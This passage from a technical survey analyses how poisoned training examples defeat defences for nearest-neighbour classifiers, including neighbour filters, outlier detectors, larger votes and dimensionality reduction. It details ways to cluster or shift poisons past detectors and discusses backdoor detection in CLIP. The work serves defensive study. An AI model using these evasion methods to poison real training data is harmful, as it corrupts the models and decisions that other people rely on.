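Another experiment used unequal classes. The poisons were labelled as ships and aimed at frogs, k was 100, and the number of frogs was reduced while the other classes kept 50 images each. The filter became less successful below about 35 frogs, or 0.7 times the size of the other classes. The large k was part of the problem, because a poison's 100 nearest neighbours could include every frog in the data and an even larger number of ships. A k of 20 would probably have worked with 35 frogs and five poisons.

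They fix this by copying the examples of each smaller class until all classes are the same size, then running the filter. This brought the filter's success rate back to nearly 100% at every class size they tried. With the fewest frog examples, it also raised the network's accuracy by 8%.

In those tests, the target belonged to the small class. Copying could backfire if the small class were instead the one the attacker wants predicted, because the owner would then copy the poisons too. Suppose class B has ten examples, one of them a poison, and the largest class has 100. The owner copies the B examples so that each appears ten times. Each copy of the poison has the other nine as its nearest neighbours, so it passes any filter that checks up to 17 neighbours, even if everything else nearby is an A. If the owner keeps the copies for the final vote, this single poison also decides the target's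 label for any k up to 19. Making the filter ignore an example's own copies would stop a lone poison but not two placed together, since each would still have ten copies of the other beside it.

### Comparing a near neighbourhood with a wider one

A tight cluster of poisons can form the majority among a point's closest neighbours but not over a wider area. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) base a test called neighbourhood class comparison on this in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*. For each training example, the test finds the majority label among the nearest s examples and among the nearest 2s, without using the example's own label. It flags the example as a poison if the two majority labels differ.

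The defence is meant for Beta Poisoning, an attack on linear classifiers that builds each poison as a weighted sum of real examples from one class and labels it as another. The poisons end up close together near the centre of the first class. Gulciftci and Gursoy used two classes at a time and a poisoning rate of 20%.

| Dataset | Share of poisons flagged | Share of flagged examples that were poisons |
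|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 61.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 95% | 39.3% |

The test finds nearly all the poisoned examples, but on MNIST almost half of the examples it flags are clean. Gulciftci and Gursoy attribute this mainly to examples near the class boundary, where a slightly wider neighbourhood can easily have a different majority label. Clean examples next to poisoned ones probably contribute too, because the majority around them changes in the same way and the test doesn't take into account that their own labels are correct.

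The size of the neighbourhood also has to suit the attack. Take s = 7 and clusters of near-identical Bs among As, as before:

| Bs in the cluster | Majority of 7 nearest | Majority of 14 nearest | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | A | No |
| 5 to 7 | B | A | Yes |
| 8 | B | Tie | Depends on the tie |
| 9 or more | B | B | No |

Four poisons go undetected because both neighbourhoods have an A majority, and four are enough to win a vote with k = 7. Wilson's rule would catch those four because it looks at their labels. An owner who used both tests with these sizes would catch every cluster of up to seven, but so would a single filter of 13 neighbours. Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy on data where they already knew which examples were poisons, which a real owner cannot do.

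Two other, distance-based defences in the same study did better, with perfect scores on MNIST and CIFAR-10. All the scores measure detection of one known attack. Gulciftci and Gursoy did not retrain a classifier on the cleaned data, and they left testing against attacks designed to evade their defences for future work.

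## Removing outliers and why clustered poisons survive

Unlike a neighbour filter, which removes examples with unusual labels, outlier removal discards examples in unusual places. This defence relies on poisons having to be unlike clean data to change a model much. That is roughly true for a linear classifier, whose boundary can move a long way to fit one distant point, but it is false for a kNN, because a poison there works by being close to an input, and most inputs are in ordinary places.

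### Five detectors

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five outlier detectors. Each detector scores every training example, and the defender discards the 5% of each class with the highest scores before training a classifier.

| Detector | Score | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Class centre | Distance from the average of all examples with the same label | Examples far out in any direction |
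| Line between centres | The same distance, measured only along the line that joins the two class centres | Examples on the other class's side, or far beyond their own |
| Training loss | How badly a model trained on all the data fits the example | Labels that contradict the model |
| Low-rank subspace | Distance from the few directions that account for most of the data | Unusual combinations of features |
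| Fifth neighbour | Distance to the fifth-nearest training example | Isolated examples |

The first three detectors use labels. They compare an example labelled B with the centre of class B, or with a model's prediction, even if the example lies among examples labelled A. The other two score an example only by its position.

An attacker can defeat the fifth-neighbour test with six identical poisons, or five if the software counts a point as its own neighbour. Each poison then has its fifth-nearest neighbour at distance zero and gets the lowest possible score, however far the cluster is from the rest of the data. The owner could delete exact duplicates, but Koh and colleagues point out that the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy without breaking up the cluster.

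Clustering also helps poisons evade the subspace and loss detectors. A group of poisons can pull the subspace towards itself, and fitting a group reduces a model's training loss more than fitting a single point. Clustering does little against the two detectors based on centres, because a few per cent of the data cannot move an average far.

### What happened to a linear classifier

Koh and colleagues attacked a linear support vector machine, a classifier trained to leave a wide margin on both sides of its boundary. The attacker adds poisons equal to 3% of the clean data. He knows the clean training data, the test set and the owner's training procedure. He places poisons only where the two centre-based detectors accept them, and relies mainly on clustering to pass the other detectors.

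If the detectors accept a fixed convex region (one without dents or holes) for each class, an attacker can cluster his poisons without weakening the attack, because copies of two points, one per class, can produce any model that scattered poisons can, with no more poisons in total.

| Dataset | Clean training examples | Poisons | Test error before | Test error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 4,137 | 124 | 3% | 24% |
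| IMDB film reviews | 25,000 | 750 | 12% | 29% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 54 | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 390 | 0.7% | Almost unchanged |

Koh and colleagues applied the five detectors one at a time, and these are the errors under whichever detector worked best. The attacker had designed the poisons to pass all five, so he did not need to know which one the owner would use.

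Earlier attacks did much worse against the same detectors. A standard method, which adjusts each poison separately to increase the error, never raised the Enron error above 10%. Another produced poisons that the model fitted badly, so the loss detector limited the error to 10%. The class-centre detector was essential, because without a limit on distance an attacker can move the boundary as far as they like. The line detector reduced the damage by a few percentage points on every dataset tested, and the loss detector did the same on Enron. The fifth-neighbour and subspace detectors had almost no effect.

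With enough poisons, an attacker can also corrupt the detector. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, tried this on the handwritten 1s and 7s with poisons equal to 30% of the data. The error reached 40%, but would have stayed below about 7% if the detector had used only clean data. Thirty per cent is far more than a few points, except in very small classes. In a class with ten clean examples, a single poison moves the centre one eleventh of the way towards itself.

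### A weak attack that suits kNN

One attack that failed against a linear classifier would have done much better against a kNN. Koh and colleagues let the attacker take real emails from the test set, reverse their labels and add them to the training data, provided the emails passed the class-centre test. With a 3% budget, this raised the linear classifier's error by about two percentage points, and they concluded that an attacker must control features as well as labels.

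For a kNN with k = 1, each poisoned copy becomes the nearest neighbour of the email it copies and changes that email's prediction, unless a clean training email has identical features. If the attacker copies 124 different test emails that the classifier had labelled correctly, this adds 124 errors among the 1,035 test emails and raises the error rate by 12 percentage points. These poisons have the same features as genuine emails.

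The fifth-neighbour and subspace detectors are particularly weak against copies like these. A lone copy of the target gets the same score the target would get if it were in the training set. If the threshold discards 5% of clean examples and the target is a typical input, the detector has about a 5% chance of catching the copy.

More copies make the fifth-neighbour test even weaker. In the ten-label example, the attacker needed three insertions at the target. The five nearest neighbours of each poison are the other two poisons, at distance zero, and clean examples at 1, 2 and 3 cm, so its score is 3. A single clean example in the same place would score 5.

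### A target at the edge of its class

The class-centre detector does better because it measures how far a poison is from the centre of its labelled class. Suppose class A is centred at (0, 0) and class B at (6, 0), in centimetres. The classes overlap, and the owner discards any point labelled B that is more than 7 cm from B's centre. The classifier uses k = 1, and each target's nearest clean example is 1 cm away, so the attacker has to place a point labelled B within 1 cm of the target.

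| Position of the A target | Distance from B's centre to an exact copy | Distance from B's centre to the best-placed poison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), near the middle of A | 6.1 cm | 5.1 cm | Both pass |
| (−1.5, 0), slightly to the far side | 7.5 cm | 6.5 cm | The owner discards the copy, but the other poison passes |
| (−4, 3), at the far edge | 10.4 cm | 9.4 cm | The owner discards both |

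The test protects the third target completely, because every position close enough to change the prediction is too far from B's centre. It does not protect the first target, which is a more typical input. If the class centres were 15 cm apart with the same threshold, the test would protect all three targets. How much it helps therefore depends on how far apart the classes are relative to the spread within each.

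With many features, classes can be easy to tell apart and still look widely spread by this measure. Suppose there are 100 independent features, each with a variance of 1 within a class, and the class centres are 4 units apart. A flat boundary halfway between the centres classifies about 98% of inputs correctly. A typical example lies about 10 units from its own class centre, and 95% of B examples lie within about 11.2 units of B's centre. A poison labelled B and placed on a typical A target is √(10² + 4²) ≈ 10.8 units from B's centre, so it passes the test. The test would discard B-labelled copies of only about three in ten A targets, mostly those far from A's centre.

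The line detector is much better at finding such copies. Along the line between the centres, 95% of Bs lie within 2 units of B's centre, while a copy of a typical A target is 4 units away. The detector would therefore discard copies of about 98% of A targets.

But the attacker does not have to copy the target exactly. With 1,000 training examples in each class, a typical target's nearest clean example is about 11 units away. The attacker can take the target's features, shift them by 4 units in the direction from A's centre to B's, and label the result B. This poison is still much closer to the target than any clean example is. It also lies at the same distance and direction from B's centre as the target does from A's.

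If the target is a random member of A, the poison therefore has the same distribution as a random member of B, and its label is correct. No detector that examines points one at a time can tell the two apart better than by guessing. With k = 7 the attacker needs four such poisons, and they can differ from one another because there are about 11 units of room around the target.

This case is idealised because real features depend on one another. The nearest clean example is therefore usually closer to the target than it would be with 100 independent features, which leaves the attacker less room to place a poisoned point. If the nearest clean example were only 1 unit from a typical A target, a point labelled B that was close enough to change the prediction would be at least 3 units from B's centre along the line, and the line detector would discard it. An attacker who works with images must also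 find an image that the encoder maps to the right place.

Peri and colleagues tested two outlier detectors against clean-label poisons, but to protect neural networks rather than nearest-neighbour classifiers. Against feature collisions, where the poisons lie close to a target from another class, discarding the 1% of each class farthest from its centre removed 395 of 800 poisons and stopped half of the attacks. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around each class, removed only 168. The class-centre test removed nearly all the convex polytope poisons, but it also discarded 9.1% of the clean images, about twice as many as the neighbour filter.

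### Examples that are too close together

If clustered poisons pass a test for isolation, an owner can look for examples that are suspiciously close together. Two of Gulciftci and Gursoy's defences had perfect scores against Beta Poisoning. One checks for this closeness by averaging each example's distances to the nearest 10% of the training set and flagging the example if the average is too low. The other uses a distance threshold to find examples near the centre of the opposite class.

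The first defence works because, at a poisoning rate of 20%, most of a poison's neighbours are other poisons. An attack on a single kNN prediction can use far fewer poisons. With 1,000 training examples, the test averages the distances to 100 neighbours. Each of four identical poisons has three neighbours at distance zero and 97 at ordinary distances, which lowers its average by only about 3%. Averaging over three neighbours would expose the group, but it would also flag harmless duplicates, such as repeated photographs.

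### Attackers who know the detector

Poisons in a small cluster stand out when each example is compared with a random sample of the data instead of all of it. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* to protect CLIP, a neural network. Their dataset had 2.3 million image-caption pairs, 0.01% of them with a backdoor trigger. They scored each image by its distance to its 16th-nearest neighbour in a random batch of 2,048. Such a batch contains 0.2 poisons on average, so a poison's neighbours are nearly always clean. A random poison scored higher than a random clean image 99.75% of the time.

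At a poisoning rate of 10%, a batch contains about 205 poisons, and the figure fell to 95.4%. The figures for two detectors that compare an example's local density with that of its neighbours fell to about 64%. Using the 256th neighbour, a rank higher than the number of poisons in the batch, brought all three figures back to nearly 100%.

Huang and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew about the detector. They let him control the encoder's training and penalise high outlier scores for his poisons, which is more power than a poisoner normally has. Detection improved slightly, from 99.86% to 100% for the density score he was trying to lower. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one trigger and one way of adapting. The attacker did not, for example, choose different images or spread his poisons among clean ones.

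Random batches would help a kNN outlier filter detect six identical poisons in an empty region. With a training set of 60,000 examples, a batch of 2,048 that contains one of the poisons has only about a 16% chance of containing any of the other five. But a poison beside an ordinary target has clean examples at ordinary distances in every batch, so it still passes the filter.

One of their results seems to contradict this. They paired copies of an ordinary image with captions about bananas, and a random poison scored higher than a random clean image 99.96% of the time. However, they had trained the encoder on these false pairs, which probably moved the image's features away from those of similar images. In a kNN with a frozen encoder, the encoder isn't trained on the false pairs, so the copies would stay where the original was.

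Recent research gives little reason to expect outlier removal to withstand a determined attacker. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) studies models that predict numbers. Its attacker does not know which defence the owner uses, but gets past the existing defences tested by keeping the poisons inconspicuous. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026), an attack on malware detectors succeeded 92% of the time without a defence, and nearly as often against most combinations of detector and defence. The paper notes that most defences rely on poisons looking abnormal in some way.

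Newer defences have the same difficulty. According to *TraceGuard* (2026), the central problem is that an attacker can optimise away whatever feature a detector relies on. *SAGE* (2026) compares training examples with a small set already verified as clean or poisoned. It makes no claim about an attacker who knows that set, and leaves tests of adaptive attacks to future work. No published evaluation seems to test outlier removal for a kNN against an attacker who knows the detector.

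### Where outlier removal is useful

Outlier removal works well against attackers who do not plan for it. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) explains why attacks on linear classifiers often produce outliers. The classifier's error keeps growing as the poison moves away from the genuine data, so the most damaging poison lies at the limit of the values the attacker may use. Distance-based detectors found such poisons reliably. Koh and colleagues note that the paper's detector measures distances only to trusted examples, so poisons clustered together do not make each other look normal.

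Outlier detection also finds problems that nobody planted. When Huang and colleagues inspected the highest-scoring images in an ordinary web dataset, they found placeholder pictures with text saying that an image was no longer available. They also found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with the same caption, which had created an unintended backdoor in a publicly released model. Outlier detection also suits isolated mislabelled examples. If the classes are far apart, a single point labelled B among points of class A is far from B's centre, although a neighbour filter would usually find it too.

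Extreme values that distort feature scaling are easy to catch, but only in the raw data. Suppose there are 100 features and the attacker inserts an example with average values in all but one, where its value is 10,000 and clean values range from 0 to 100. The owner would find it immediately by checking that column. After the owner rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1, however, the poison is only about 1 unit from the centre of the data. Ordinary examples are about 2.9 units away if their values are evenly spread, so the poison looks more typical than they do.

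The main drawback of removing outliers is that it can also remove genuine but rare examples. If a reference set contains five cells of a rare type, far from all the others, each has only four neighbours of its own kind. Its fifth neighbour is therefore far away, and the fifth-neighbour test could discard all five cells. Six identical poisons in the same place would pass, because each has the other five as its nearest neighbours.

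## Larger votes, fewer dimensions and more data

Neighbour filters and outlier removal both depend on finding the poisoned points. An owner can also leave those points in the data and change the classifier to reduce their influence, for instance by letting more neighbours vote or by measuring distances with different features. Collecting more data protects a kNN much less than one might expect.

### Letting more neighbours vote

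At k = 5,000, the setting Jia and colleagues used, the safe budget is at most 2,499 poisons if ties go against the winner, and only a unanimous vote reaches that figure. CIFAR-10 has exactly 5,000 training images per class, so a unanimous vote would require every image of the target's class to be closer to the target than any image from another class.

The correct label cannot get more votes than its class has training examples, so no choice of k makes a correct prediction safe against more corrupted points than half the class size. Once k is large enough to include all the nearby examples of the correct class, raising it further adds only votes for other classes and shrinks the correct label's lead. The table shows this for a target whose 40 nearest examples are As, with only Bs beyond them.

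| k | Votes for A and B | Safe budget |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7–0 | 3 |
| 21 | 21–0 | 10 |
| 39 | 39–0 | 19 |
| 61 | 40–21 | 9 |
| 79 | 40–39 | 0 |
| 81 | 40–41 | None, because the label is already wrong |

The best k for this target is about 40. A larger k would work better for a target in the middle of a larger group, so no single value suits every input. With only ten mangrove points, as in the mapping tutorial, a classifier with k = 21 might never predict mangrove.

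Jia and colleagues measured the trade-off by varying k and r on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Smaller values gave higher accuracy without an attack, but their certified accuracy fell faster as the number of poisons rose. Cross-validation measures only ordinary accuracy, so it tends to select values that are easy to attack. An owner who expects up to e poisons could instead pick the k with the highest certified accuracy against e poisons, ideally using data that outsiders cannot reach.

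The whole curve can be summarised by the average, across predictions, of the fewest changes needed to make each one wrong, counting zero for those already wrong. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) proves that this average equals the sum of the worst-case accuracies at budgets of 0, 1, 2 and so on, if the attacker may use a different poisoned set for each input. In the earlier example of five inputs and k = 11, the accuracies were 80%, 60%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 20%, which add up to 2.8. The five predictions take 6, 4, 3, 1 and 0 changes, which also average 2.8. The average can hide weak predictions, such as the one in this example that a single relabelling makes wrong.

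Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody also attacked several kinds of classifier on MNIST, one target at a time. The more accurate classifiers, especially convolutional neural networks, tended to be more vulnerable. They tentatively suggest that a model that fits its training data closely is easier to mislead at a chosen input. This matches kNN, which at k = 1 fits its training data perfectly and needs only one poisoned point to change a prediction.

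### Better features

A larger k makes kNN more robust to poisoning but less accurate, while better features can improve both robustness and accuracy. Jia and colleagues replaced their histograms of oriented gradients with features from CLIP and kept k at 5,000. On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, kNN's certified accuracy rose by 43.0 percentage points. To withstand 500 poisons, the winning class must lead by at least 1,001 votes if ties go against it, and many more inputs have such a lead when the encoder puts images of the same class close together.

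This result assumes that CLIP itself is clean. CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs, so the owner is less exposed to poisons among the 50,000 stored images but has to trust a far larger collection. Better features also do not raise the limit set by k.

kNN's lead over the ensemble defences also seems to come more from features that work well with few examples than from voting among neighbours. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* revisits the comparison on CIFAR-10 but replaces the neural networks in Deep Partition Aggregation with rNN classifiers. These use the same histograms as Jia and colleagues and abstain when no training example is within their radius. With this change, the ensemble's certified accuracy was similar to that of kNN and rNN.

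The same paper improved the neural ensembles by training them on randomly transformed copies of their images. The networks then needed only about half as much data for the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a quarter to a third as much on a set of traffic signs, so the owner could split the data into more parts. The number of poisons the ensemble could withstand roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

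### Fewer dimensions

When data has many dimensions, one insertion can affect many targets, which suggests removing some dimensions. Vartanian and colleagues tested this with principal component analysis on the two real datasets they had attacked, MNIST and HAPT, using a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier. The table gives the classifier's error without an attack and the share of the data's variance that the remaining dimensions preserve.

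| Dimensions | MNIST, variance kept | MNIST, error | HAPT, variance kept | HAPT, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (784 or 561) | 100% | 10.2% | 100% | 8.7% |
| 512 | 99.9% | 12.6% | 100% | 9.3% |
| 128 | 93.6% | 11.1% | 98.3% | 8.1% |
| 32 | 74.5% | 10.3% | 89.1% | 11.1% |
| 8 | 43.8% | 20.1% | 77.4% | 21.7% |
| 2 | 16.9% | 61.3% | 66.1% | 43.1% |

On MNIST, reducing the data to 32 dimensions cut the attacker's success by 26% with one insertion and by 12% with twenty, and barely changed the classifier's error. On HAPT, the same reduction cut the attacker's success by only 8% to 11% and raised the error from 8.7% to 11.1%, a relative increase of about 28%.

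The errors come from 1,000 held-out examples and are fairly noisy. With 512 dimensions, MNIST keeps 99.9% of its variance, so the distances between images barely change and the error should not change much either. But it rose by 2.4 percentage points, the same increase as on HAPT at 32 dimensions. The true increase on HAPT could therefore be smaller or larger than measured. Below 32 dimensions, the loss of accuracy is clear.

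Reducing the dimensions makes no difference to an attacker with a single target, because copies placed at the target work equally well in two dimensions and in 784. It only lowers the number of other targets that each poisoned point can affect, which is why it helped in an experiment with 50 targets and at most 20 insertions.

Reducing dimensions with principal component analysis may even make clean-label poisons easier to build. An attacker can change an image along the discarded directions without moving it in the classifier's feature space. On MNIST, those directions hold about a quarter of the variance when 32 dimensions are kept.

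The owner also computes the principal components from data that may contain poisons. An example at distance R from the mean of n examples adds about R²/n to the variance in its own direction. Among 10,000 examples, a single poison would have to lie about 100 of the leading component's standard deviations from the mean to replace that component. The fixed limits on pixel values probably rule this out, but features without limits would need a range check first.

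### More data with the same k

If k is fixed, a larger training set does not raise the number of insertions that guarantee success. At k = 7, four copies of a B example at the target win the vote whether the training set has a thousand examples or a billion. Those four copies are a smaller share of a larger training set, so an attacker who can corrupt a given share of the data can attack a larger set more easily.

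More data makes some attacks harder. An attacker who can only delete examples has to remove more As before enough Bs become nearest neighbours. Each inserted example also becomes a neighbour of fewer targets, because each target's existing neighbours are closer. How much closer depends on the dimension. If the data fill a d-dimensional space evenly, the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of training examples. A hundred times as much data cuts that distance by 90% in two dimensions, but by only 13% in 32.

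To resist an attacker who controls a fixed share p of the data, the owner has to increase k along with n. The attacker can place all pn poisoned points near one target, and even a unanimous vote withstands them only if k exceeds 2pn. With n = 60,000, as in MNIST, and p = 1%, there are 600 poisoned points and k must be at least 1,201. If only a share q of the neighbours votes for the winner and the rest vote for one rival, the winner leads by (2q − 1)k votes, so k has to exceed 2pn/(2q − 1).

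| Vote without an attack | Smallest k that withstands 600 poisons |
|---|---|
| Unanimous | 1,201 |
| 90% to 10% | 1,501 |
| 80% to 20% | 2,001 |
| 60% to 40% | 6,001 |

The last figure is about the number of training images MNIST has of each digit.

This requirement conflicts with the classical theory of kNN. The error is guaranteed to approach the lowest achievable level as the data grow only if k increases without limit while k/n shrinks to zero. Increasing k averages out randomness in the labels, and shrinking k/n restricts the neighbours to an ever smaller region around the target, where the labels resemble those at the target. If k stays at 2% of n, that region does not keep shrinking as data are added.

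In many dimensions the region is also very wide. When the data fill a cube evenly, a smaller cube with 2% of the examples is 14% as wide as the whole in two dimensions, 68% in ten and 88% in 32. Reducing the dimensions therefore lets an owner raise k without bringing in such distant voters, a benefit that the experiments with k = 1 could not measure.

The conflict disappears if the attacker's budget grows more slowly than the data. If he controls 100 of 10,000 examples, the required k is 201, about 2% of the data. If he controls 1,000 of a million, it is 2,001, about 0.2%, and if he controls 10,000 of 100 million, it is 20,001, about 0.02%.

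With a fixed radius, an rNN gets more votes as the data grows, without any tuning. In the earlier example with 900 As and 100 Bs inside the radius, an attacker needed 801 insertions. With ten times the data, there would be about 9,000 As and 1,000 Bs, and the attacker would need about 8,000. But the neighbourhood never shrinks as data is added, which is also the drawback of making k a fixed share of n.

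### How wide a neighbourhood should be under attack

Zhao and Wan (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack*, work out the best compromise for a relative of rNN. Their method predicts a number from the training values within a distance h of the input, and it limits the pull of extreme values. The attacker may change the values of q of the N training examples but not their positions. In d dimensions, a neighbourhood holds roughly N × h^d examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error at the worst point is at most

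q/(N h^d) + h + 1/√(N h^d).

The first term is the share of poisons in a neighbourhood when the attacker puts them all there. The second reflects how much the true values vary across the neighbourhood, and the third is random noise. A wider neighbourhood dilutes the poisons and averages out noise, but also mixes in less relevant examples. When the poisons matter more than the noise, the best h and the resulting error are both about (q/N)^(1/(d+1)). Zhao and Wan prove that no other method can do better, apart from constant and logarithmic factors.

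If an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, the worst-point error stops falling at some level, however much data the owner collects. Cutting the poisoned share from 1% to 0.01% lowers that level by 90% in one dimension but by only about a third in ten.

In a one-dimensional simulation with 10,000 examples, about 1,000 lie close enough to a typical input to affect its prediction. With 500 poisons split between two places, roughly a quarter of the values in each place are false, and the prediction stays close to the truth. With 2,000 poisons, most of the values there are false, and the predicted curve has a large spike in both places.

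Zhao and Wan remove the spikes by replacing the predicted curve with the closest curve that never changes faster than a chosen rate. This worked well against concentrated attacks in one and two dimensions, but it requires much more computation as the number of dimensions grows. A similar correction for a classifier would erase small regions of one label surrounded by another, including genuine rare classes, as large neighbour filters do.

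### Limits from learning theory

More general results also depend on whether the attacker's share of the data shrinks to zero or stays fixed as the data grow. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody consider problems in which some rule from a known family, such as linear classifiers, labels the clean data perfectly. If the attacker's share shrinks to zero, every family that is learnable without an attack remains learnable with one, and the learner can certify its predictions. Their proof uses a vote among classifiers trained on separate parts of the data, much like Levine and Feizi's method.

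When an attacker can corrupt a fixed share p of the training data, a learning method whose error would eventually fall to zero without an attack can be very vulnerable. For linear classifiers, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody show that a targeted attacker can push such a method's error close to 100% on some data distributions. A method that accepts a small error even without an attack can do far better. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) prove in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that the lowest achievable error is proportional to V × p, where V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family's classification rules can label in every possible way.

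An example with rare groups shows where this product comes from. A reference collection might contain twenty rare cell types, each making up 0.5% of the data, where the labels of one type give no information about the labels of the others. An attacker who can corrupt 0.5% of the data can relabel every example of the target's type, and no method can then recover the right answer from the other types. The target can be an input of any of the twenty types, which together make up 20 × 0.5%, or 10%, of all inputs.

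Labels are often partly random, so even the best rule makes mistakes. Hanneke and colleagues show that, in this case, an attacker can make any method that does not use randomness err at least twice as often as the best rule. In their main example, the learner sees many tosses of a coin and has to guess one more, but the attacker knows the result of that toss and can alter some of the others. With 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and 1% of them poisoned, the attacker can make the majority wrong about 98% of the time, because the numbers of heads and tails usually differ by less than 200, and altering 100 tosses can reverse a lead that small.

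*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that randomness solves much of this problem. In the coin example, the learner can take the majority of a random sample of about 1/p tosses. A sample of 101 contains one poisoned toss on average. Altering one toss helps the attacker only if the split would otherwise be 51–50 against them, which happens about 8% of the time with a fair coin. The attacker therefore raises the error from 50% to about 58% instead of 98%. In general, the best achievable error exceeds the best rule's error by about √(V × p), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

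More data does not remove this extra error. For any learning method, Chornomaz and colleagues construct a data distribution on which the extra error keeps returning to that level as the training set grows. But a learner can achieve the same guarantee even if the attacker sees its random choices in advance.

These results describe growth rates, and the constants in the proofs are too large for practical use. The upper bound of Chornomaz and colleagues is below 100% only if V × p is less than about four in a million. The theorems also do not give an error for kNN. At k = 1, kNN can reproduce any labelling of distinct stored examples, so its VC dimension is infinite. The coin problem is still a fair model of the vote in one neighbourhood, with each toss representing a neighbour.

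Even with random sampling, a kNN still needs a wide neighbourhood. Suppose 1% of a collection is poisons, all at the target, and the other examples nearby are all As. If the owner draws 100 examples at random and uses k = 7, the sample contains the four poisons needed to win the vote only about 2% of the time. But the seven nearest examples in the sample represent 7% of the data, while outvoting the poisons without sampling would require 1,201 neighbours out of 60,000, or about 2%.

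A kNN with a fixed k can tolerate far fewer poisons than the limit given by the lethal dose conjecture, which is about N/n for a training set of N examples and a task that takes n examples to learn. If n is 100, a training set of 60,000 might tolerate several hundred poisons, but a kNN with k = 7 tolerates at most three.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proves the conjecture in a few simple settings. One corresponds to a perfect encoder, which puts each class in its own tight cluster. With C equally common classes, learning takes at least on the order of C examples, and corrupting on the order of 1/C of the data defeats any defence. A kNN comes close to this limit if k equals the class size. With ten classes of 5,000 examples and perfect features, this kNN withstands 2,499 poisons, or about 5% of the data, and no defence could do better by more than a constant factor.

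The conjecture concerns attacks on one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates the power of attackers who want to lower overall accuracy, because the poisons that work against one input may not combine with those that work against another. Joint certification for rNN relies on the same fact.

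### Caps per source and trusted examples

An owner could also limit how many votes any one contributor has. If each study were limited to ten of the 500 votes in the cell-annotation software, an attacker would need at least 26 studies, instead of one, to be sure of a majority.

The strictest version allows one vote per source. The classifier finds each source's closest example to the target, and the k sources with the closest examples vote. Corrupting a source then replaces at most one vote, so the certificate of Jia and colleagues applies with sources in place of examples. A unanimous vote of 21 sources would be safe against ten corrupted ones, however many examples each submits.

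Such a cap works only if there are good checks on who counts as a source. It would achieve little on a website where anyone can open a hundred accounts, and more in a database whose curators approve each submission. It would also hurt rare classes, because a cell type that only five studies have recorded could get at most five of the 21 votes. Neither Jia and colleagues nor Vartanian and colleagues tested caps of this kind, so the case for them rests on counting, without any measurement of how much they would reduce accuracy.

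Trusted examples can provide a guarantee that holds for any number of poisoned points. They need reserved votes, because in an ordinary kNN an attacker could push them out of the k nearest. One arrangement gives three votes to each of the five nearest trusted examples and one vote to each of the eleven nearest other examples. If all five trusted examples agree, their label wins by at least 15 votes to 11, whatever anyone inserts, deletes or relabels among the other examples.

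The text descriptions in Lai and colleagues' classifier play a similar role. But the five nearest trusted examples help only if they are reasonably close to the target. Where trusted data are sparse, all five may belong to another class and outvote eleven correct neighbours.
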